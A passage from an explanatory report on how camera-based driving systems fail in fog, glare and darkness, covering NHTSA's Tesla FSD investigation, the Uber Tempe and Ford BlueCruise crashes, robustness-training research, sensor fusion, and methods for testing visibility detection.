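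The defence is partly reasonable, because people can see these conditions too. But it assumes that drivers know which conditions the cameras fail in. In 2024 NHTSA suspected that the drivers in the first four crashes might not have known they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain (the roads, weather and light in which the system is meant to work). In 2026 it wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to step in.

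The July letter lists 15 public statements and asks whether each matches what the system can do. One is Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another is Musk's reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, in which he wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Earlier, Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had questioned Tesla about planned changes to how much attention the system demands, citing company statements from August 2025 that an update would reduce the need for driver attention (Topka, 2025).

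These statements are better evidence about Tesla's marketing than about the nine crashes. No public evidence shows which of the statements, if any, the drivers had seen. Some were made after the fatal crash of November 2023, such as Musk's reply in December 2025 that texting while using FSD was allowed depending on the surrounding traffic.

Tesla also monitors the driver, mainly with a cabin camera that tracks the face and eyes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) cites the owner's manual as saying that this monitoring does not work in poor lighting, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. A low sun could therefore weaken both the road cameras and the driver monitoring, since it dazzles the cameras and leads drivers to put on sunglasses. Whether this happened in any of the nine crashes is unknown.

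Drivers' own accounts are limited evidence. After a Tesla struck a parked patrol car at a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had neither independently confirmed that FSD was active nor established any visibility problem. The car's data logs could show whether FSD was active.

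### Photon counting and "Radar Saves Us"

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The term presumably means that the software uses readings close to the sensor's raw counts instead of a processed picture. This could help because raw readings distinguish more levels of brightness than the 256 of an ordinary image, so they can preserve faint differences that rounding would erase.

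The capability cannot restore saturated pixels or remove the photon noise in light scattered by fog or dust, so even if it completely solved the problem of glare, problems in the other conditions under investigation would remain. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests, the hardware and software versions that have the capability, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

"Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla gave NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation, has drawn the most attention. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The agency has requested the related emails, test records and technical reports.

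The contents of Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* infers that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis of cases that radar catches and cameras miss, though Electrek acknowledges that it does not know. The title could equally belong to an argument that Tesla considered and rejected. Musk said publicly that Tesla switched radar off because vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Electrek adds that Musk privately conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no such radar existed at the time. The document may help establish what Tesla knew about the risk, but the technical case for radar and lidar does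 not depend on it.

### The state of the investigation

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA gave it until 23 September to answer those (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes and the alerts, which are the most likely to help distinguish between the possible causes.

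The memo sets these dates but doesn't show that Tesla met them. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline shows neither a recall nor a closure.

Even a complete answer might tell the public little, because manufacturers can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential and supply a redacted version for the public. Sometimes there is no public version at all. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records one such answer in the file of the visibility investigation. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) shows that the questions concerned Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, rather than the crashes.

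Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot, Tesla's older system, or FSD was reported as engaged, and question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records. A report that a system was engaged does not establish that poor visibility played a part or that the system caused the crash.

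### The changing label in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had lidar and radar as well as cameras. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, published a detailed timeline of what the software had registered.

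The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. A car needs about 42 metres to stop from that speed, assuming a half-second reaction and the same braking as earlier. Darkness therefore did not prevent the system as a whole from detecting her while there was still enough distance to stop.

The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then switched between those labels before choosing "bicycle". It never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road, and at several moments it treated her as stationary. The design also did not account for people who cross away from a marked crossing.

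The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point to stop false alarms from causing sudden braking. Braking at 6 m/s² from the start of that delay would not have prevented the crash, but would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 23 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving.

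The operator had been watching a video on a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It judged that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also faulted Uber for inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor oversight of operators and weak measures against the complacency that develops when people watch a system that usually works.

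The Tempe record is far more informative than Tesla's because it contains the sequence of labels and times, but it does not show why the labels changed. The bicycle, the darkness and a lack of similar training examples are all possible reasons. A test on video could have revealed the instability even without explaining it, since the flip probability described earlier measures such changes from one frame to the next.

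### Ford's BlueCruise and stationary cars

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks that they are watching the road. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using the system hit a Honda that had stopped in a lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. On 3 March, another Mach-E hit stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing two people. The NTSB investigated both crashes, which happened in the dark at more than 70 mph.

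The BlueCruise crashes may have involved more than a failure to recognise a car at night, since the system uses radar as well as a camera. NHTSA, which opened its own investigation, reported in January 2025 that at 62 mph and above the system is designed not to respond to detections of stationary objects, because reacting to every bridge or sign would cause needless braking. The agency also found that poor illumination may limit the system's performance. Like Uber's one-second delay, the speed rule reduces false alarms but makes the system respond more slowly, or not at all, to some real dangers.

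The crashes could therefore have happened because the camera did not recognise the stopped cars in the dark, or because the software did not use information it had about them. In either case the drivers may also have been at fault, since both were supposed to be watching the road. But at 70 mph a car needs about 97 metres to stop, even if the driver reacts in half a second. Headlamp light at that distance is about a thirty-seventh as strong as on a track dummy 16 metres away, so even an attentive driver might have seen an unlit car too late.

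A tester without access to the software could distinguish between the two explanations on a track by driving towards a soft dummy car, by day and by night, at speeds just below and just above 62 mph. If the car brakes only below 62 mph, both by day and by night, the speed rule is probably responsible. If it brakes by day but not by night at the same speed, the cause is more likely to be poor recognition in the dark.

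## Reducing the failures and checking the repair

Developers have four main ways to reduce these failures. They can train a model on degraded images, restore each image before recognition, add sensors that work better in fog or darkness, or make the system detect bad conditions and slow down or hand control to the driver. Any of these can raise the score on a familiar test without helping much in conditions the developer did not try.

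### Training on degraded images

The simplest remedy is to add blurred, noisy or foggy copies of the training images, with the same labels. In the generalisation study, Geirhos and colleagues trained several ResNet-50-type networks from scratch, each on a single type of degradation. The networks consistently beat people by a large margin on the type they had trained on. This architecture can therefore handle strong blur and noise if its training images contain them.

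Training on one degradation seldom helped with others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, though the two look much alike to people. Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks on eight kinds of picture each, leaving out one of the two noises. Accuracy on the missing noise was 11 to 14 per cent, compared with more than 70 per cent for a network trained on it and about 6 per cent for guessing.

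Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, dispute the claim that such training does not transfer. They trained eight network designs on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures. In the stronger version, blur widths of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels were equally common. Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of image damage added by software, including several kinds of noise that were absent from the training pictures.

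Blur training probably helps with noise because both degradations hide fine detail first, so a network that has learned to use coarse detail handles both better. Fog instead reduces the contrast of fine and coarse detail by the same factor. Strong blur training did not help with fog, frost, snow, changed brightness or reduced contrast. A developer could therefore report a large average gain on ImageNet-C for a model that is no better in fog.

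To expose this kind of false repair, a tester should use a degradation from a family that the developer left out of training. If the developer won't disclose the training mixture, the tester can make up unusual distortions, as Li and colleagues did. For fog, the tester should use both the distance-based formula and real foggy pictures. A model that improves on ImageNet-C's fog but on neither of these has probably learned ImageNet-C's cloud pattern.

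### Training for shape

Training a ResNet-50 only on pictures restyled as paintings raised its shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent, but made it worse at recognising blurred images and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 60.2 per cent, compared with 76.1 for the standard network. When Geirhos and colleagues trained on both painted and ordinary pictures, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 74.6 per cent and the mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 69.3. Results improved for fog and for defocus, glass and motion blur, but not for zoom blur or brightness.

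The 2026 comparison by Kihara and colleagues shows the side effects of several such methods on one design, ResNet-34. The first five numeric columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Normal | Grayscale | Sketches | Black and white | Silhouettes | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9 | 62.5 | 23.7 | 41.4 | 3.3 | 0.21 |
| With added noise | 74.4 | 63.3 | 25.4 | 45.4 | 4.1 | 0.26 |
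| Painted and ordinary pictures | 72.2 | 62.5 | 30.8 | 51.6 | 5.4 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial | 66.0 | 49.5 | 21.3 | 29.8 | 3.3 | 0.57 |
| Grayscale teacher | 74.6 | 69.5 | 25.6 | 45.6 | 3.6 | 0.25 |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7 | 64.6 | 28.1 | 49.0 | 5.4 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training finds the tiny pixel changes to each picture that most increase the network's error, then trains the network on the changed pictures. This makes the network rely less on fine texture. Kihara and colleagues suggest that the network may then rely more on colour, which would explain why it kept only 75 per cent of its accuracy on grayscale copies, compared with 85 per cent for the standard network.

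The adversarially trained network had the highest shape bias in the table, yet it did worse than the standard network on sketches, black-and-white pictures and edge drawings (4.4 per cent against 10.8 on edge drawings), and no better on silhouettes. A buyer who compared only shape bias would have picked the network that was worst at recognising objects without their colour and texture.

The last two rows use distillation, in which a network learns to match the label scores of a second network, the teacher, as well as the correct labels. Accuracy on grayscale rose by 7 points with a teacher trained on grayscale pictures, and accuracy on normal photographs did not fall. This is the smallest such loss of any repair in the table, but the training included grayscale copies, so it is another case of a network doing well on a degradation it was trained on. Its score on edge drawings fell to 7.9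 per cent.

The event-camera teacher learned from a sensor that records only changes in brightness, which mostly occur at edges when something moves. Its student handled missing colour and texture better than the standard network. However, it lost 4.2 points on normal photographs and became more sensitive to reduced contrast, which is the main effect of fog. The event recordings came from photographs displayed on a monitor, so the experiment did not use the sensor's ability to cope with very dark and very bright scenes.

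No method got more than 5.4 per cent of the silhouettes right, though faulty cut-outs may account for part of that failure.

### Training modelled on infants' sight

Newborn babies see a blurry world with little colour, and some researchers think this helps them learn to recognise objects robustly. Part of the evidence comes from children in India who were born blind and gained sight through cataract surgery. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues report in *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* that removing colour markedly reduced recognition in ten such children but not in normally sighted children of the same age. The children who had surgery may have learned to depend on colour because they had good colour vision as soon as they could see, according to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*.

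Wallis and Martin reanalysed the data in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition* and disagree. The original analysis compared drops in percentage points, which understate changes near 100 per cent. In odds, a fall from 98 to 95 per cent (49 to 1 to 19 to 1) is larger than a fall from 80 to 65 per cent (4 to 1 to 1.9 to 1). On that scale, the data favoured a model in which both groups' performance falls equally. All the children had also seen the grayscale pictures first, so practice could explain some of the improvement with colour.

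The same training can work for a network whether or not children learn this way. In the 2024 work, a network trained on grayscale pictures and then colour ones recognised both, while one trained only on colour did badly on grayscale. Training on colour first and grayscale second worked less well.

Training on blurred pictures gives a weaker result. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025), in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, trained networks on blurred pictures for the first half of training and sharp ones for the second. This worked better overall than training on sharp pictures alone, but the networks partly forgot how to handle blur. Slowing the network's changes in the second half recovered at most 6 points. Mixing blurred and sharp pictures throughout is probably the better method. *Does training with blurred images bring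 convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that mixed training gave the most tolerance to blur, and that blur training hardly improved the recognition of global shape.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) modelled how sight develops from birth to age 25. In their main version, each pass through the training pictures stood for about two months. As the simulated age increased, the pictures became less blurred and gained colour. The method also removed the spatial-frequency components too weak for a person of that age to see.

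This third step, which imitates poor sensitivity to contrast, mattered most. On its own, it raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73, whereas blur alone raised it to 0.41. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong coarse components mostly carry an object's layout, while weak ones carry little beyond uniform texture. When noise, blur or simulated bad weather was severe, the trained networks were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones.

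The effect on clear pictures depends on the version of the repair. On a collection of 1.5 million pictures, the balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 and lost 4.3 points on clear pictures, while a milder version reached 0.70 and gained 2 points. Suppose a repair lowers accuracy by 4.3 points on clear pictures and raises it by 20 in fog. Average accuracy then rises only if more than about 18 per cent of the pictures are foggy (4.3 / (4.3 + 20)). A car could avoid the loss on clear pictures by keeping two models and using the second only in fog, but it would have to detect the fog.

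Lu and colleagues also ran a test that can reveal when a repair only appears to work. It uses natural scenes whose parts are arranged to form one of 16 abstract shapes. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7 per cent of the shapes, and one trained on painted pictures identified only 14.3 per cent despite its high shape bias. The strongest version of the infant-inspired training reached 36.2 per cent, but the milder version reached only 16.4 per cent. A high shape bias is therefore poor evidence that a network can put a whole shape together.

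In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied a similar sequence to networks that learn from videos without labels, and reported more robust object recognition. Their combined method used the infant-like pictures for only the first 30 per cent of training and ordinary training for the rest. Neither study tested driving, so it is unknown whether such networks would find pedestrians in real fog.

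### Restoring the image

Restoration software changes a degraded picture before the recognition model receives it. Defogging can reverse the fog formula:

J = (I − A) / t + A

Dehazing software has to estimate the airlight A and, for every pixel, the transmission t. If 4 per cent of the contrast is left, as at the stopping distance in the earlier fog example, the software multiplies every difference from the airlight by 25. A rounding error of half a brightness level becomes an error of more than 12 levels, and the camera's noise grows by the same factor. Low-light enhancement has the same limit, because brightening a dark picture also multiplies its noise.

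Restoration cannot add information about the scene, but it can help a model trained on clear pictures by making a degraded picture more like its training pictures. Retraining the model on bad-weather pictures can also help, without any restoration, and it tripled HRNet's score at night. A fair test therefore compares the old model on restored pictures with a retrained model on unrestored ones. A developer who only compares the old model with and without restoration may credit the software with a gain that retraining would have delivered without it.

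Making a picture look clearer does not always make it easier to classify. Pei and colleagues, in *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?* (2018), found that the defogging methods of the time improved classification little and sometimes made it worse. The usual quality scores average over the whole picture, which hides the errors that matter most on a road. A pedestrian 106 metres away covers about 300 pixels in an image of 1,600 by 900, or 0.02 per cent of it, so software that erased the person would barely change the score. A generative model used to restore an image may also add something plausible that is not there.

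A tester with access to the images can run the detector on the same degraded frames with and without restoration, and count the pedestrians found and the false alarms at each distance. Pairs of frames of the same foggy road, one with a dummy and one without, are especially useful because they show both missed pedestrians and false alarms. For a finished car, only a track test with a dummy at a measured distance can show whether restoration makes the car brake sooner.

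### Lidar, radar and thermal cameras

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in complete darkness. Like headlamp light, its pulses have to cross any fog twice, and the echo also weakens with the square of the distance:

echo ∝ exp(−2 · β · d) / d²

Suppose a lidar can detect a dark coat at 200 metres in clear air. In fog with a visibility distance of 100 metres, where β is 0.03 per metre, the coat's echo is equally weak at about 48 metres, much less than the 78 metres needed to stop from 100 km/h. This assumes that fog affects the laser light as much as visible light, which is roughly true of the near-infrared lasers common in cars. The droplets also send back echoes, which appear as stray points close to the car, and the Apollo test showed that a few stray points can make software lose a pedestrian.

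In daytime fog, a camera still receives 24 per cent of the coat's contrast at 48 metres, so lidar may not detect people any further away than a camera does. Lidar's big advantage is at night.

Car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. Darkness does not affect it, but its resolution is coarse. The width of a radar beam is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so radar may merge a pedestrian with the parked car beside them. One pixel of a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels covers 2.5 centimetres at the same distance.

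Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so they need no light. A pedestrian stands out well on a cold night but much less when the road is as warm as the person's clothes. Thin fog affects these cameras less than ordinary ones, but in dense fog with large droplets the advantage can disappear. They don't show lane markings or signs reliably. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so they must be mounted outside the windscreen, where they collect dirt.

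Combining data from several sensors, called fusion, is limited by the same shortage of foggy training data as camera-based recognition. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), Bijelic and colleagues drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a gated camera. A gated camera sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light returns from a chosen distance, which excludes most of the light that nearer fog scatters back. They trained their network only on clear-weather data and made it give more weight to sensors whose measurements had higher entropy, meaning they varied more. A camera image that fog has turned uniformly grey therefore gets less weight. In real fog and snow, the method worked better than the other fusion methods they tried. However, entropy is an imperfect guide to a sensor's usefulness, because random noise in a dark image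 also raises it.

More recent work, such as Wang and colleagues' night tests and the heavy-snow results in *Radar2Plan*, also favours radar over cameras alone. But a car with radar may still not brake for what the radar detects, as the IIHS clothing tests showed. A tester can check for this on a track in daylight with three dummies: a normal one, one with a normal radar echo but covered in cloth that matches the background, and one that looks normal but reflects little radar. If the car brakes only for the normal dummy, it needs both sensors to detect a pedestrian, and the radar will not help when darkness or fog keeps the camera from doing so.

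### The argument for cameras alone

Elon Musk has defended Tesla's decision to drop radar by arguing that it added noise and by publicly asking which sensor a car should rely on when radar and camera disagree. A related argument is that people drive using only their eyes.

Disagreement between the camera and the radar is a real problem. Suppose the camera misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog, the radar misses 20 per cent in both, and their errors are unrelated. The camera raises one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres and the radar raises 20.

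| Rule for braking | Missed in clear weather | Missed in fog | False alarms per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2% | 50% | 1 |
| Either sensor | 0.4% | 10% | 21 |
| Both sensors | 22% | 60% | Almost none |
| Camera in clear weather, either sensor in fog | 2% | 10% | 1.2 |

If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports a pedestrian, it brakes needlessly 21 times as often as with the camera alone. If it brakes only when both do, it misses more pedestrians than it would without radar. Musk's objection holds for both of these fixed rules, but not for the rule in the last row, where the car uses radar only in fog, which makes up 1 per cent of the distance. The number of false alarms then hardly changes, while the misses in fog fall from 50 to 10 per cent.

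The comparison with human eyes is weaker. People also see badly in fog, and a car limited to visible light cannot recover contrast the fog has removed. At best, cameras would match a careful driver who slows down. Better cameras may narrow the gap in glare and darkness, and a camera-only car can be safe in fog if it drives slowly enough. But both slowing down and the radar rule in the last row require the system to detect the fog.

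### How a car can measure its own visibility

A camera can estimate fog density from objects that should look alike at different distances, such as the white dashes of a lane marking. Fog reduces the brightness difference between paint and asphalt by the factor exp(−β · d). With differences of D₁ at distance d₁ and D₂ at the greater distance d₂,

β = ln(D₁ / D₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

If the difference is 80 units at 20 metres and 44 at 40 metres, β is ln(1.82) / 20, or 0.03 per metre, and the visibility distance is 100 metres. The differences must be measured in amounts of light, not ordinary pixel values.

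The method is most accurate in thick fog. If the further dash is worn and the second difference is measured as 48 units instead of 44, the estimated visibility distance rises only from 100 to about 117 metres. If the true visibility distance were 500 metres, the second difference would be 71, and the same error of 4 units would raise the estimate to over 900 metres. The method also needs dashes, so it does not work on snowy or unmarked roads.

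A patch of the image that stays the same while the rest of the scene moves suggests a drop or dirt on the lens, and a large area of pixels at the maximum value of 255 suggests glare. A car with a detailed map can measure how close it gets to each mapped road sign before detecting it, and compare that distance with the usual distance on clear days. If lidar or radar keeps detecting vehicles that the camera misses, the camera's view has probably worsened. The recognition model's confidence is a poor substitute for these checks, because Fauzan and Surya found that it can stay high in thick fog.

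All these estimates fluctuate, so the developer has to choose when to warn. Suppose a check made once a second gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of clear seconds, which is 36 an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one in 280 hours if the errors were independent. The real improvement would be smaller, because the same shadow or wet patch can cause several false alarms in a row. Requiring three alarms also delays the warning. At 100 km/h, the car travels 83 metres in those three seconds, more than the 78 metres it needs to stop.

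If missing real fog is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should react whenever the probability of fog exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. A loud alarm at that level would nearly always be false. A better design uses two thresholds. The car slows down and leaves a longer gap when the probability passes the lower threshold, and alerts the driver only when it passes the higher one.

### Limiting where and how fast the car drives

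Once the car has an estimate of visibility, it can limit its speed. Suppose its detector needs 20 per cent of the contrast of a dark object. In daytime fog, that much is left at 0.54 times the visibility distance. With a half-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s², the highest safe speeds are:

| Visibility distance | Distance at which 20 per cent of contrast is left | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
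| 200 m | 107 m | 119 km/h |
| 100 m | 54 m | 81 km/h |
| 50 m | 27 m | 55 km/h |
| 25 m | 13 m | 36 km/h |

On a wet road, where braking is weaker, the speeds would have to be lower. A manufacturer can also exclude thick fog from the operational design domain, so that the system will not start in it. This is the cheapest repair and needs no better recognition, but it works only if the car detects thick fog before entering it. A driver who has been watching the system rather than steering may then have to take over in the worst visibility of the trip.

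To test degradation detection, a tester can drive the car into fog of measured density at several speeds and record the visibility distance at which it first warns or slows down. Repeating the runs with dust, low sun, a wet lens and an unlit road will show whether the detector responds only to white images. Long drives in clear weather are also necessary, because a car that warns constantly would pass every fog test. The tester should also report the share of driving time when the system was available. Otherwise a manufacturer could lower its crash rate by having the system switch off in drizzle.
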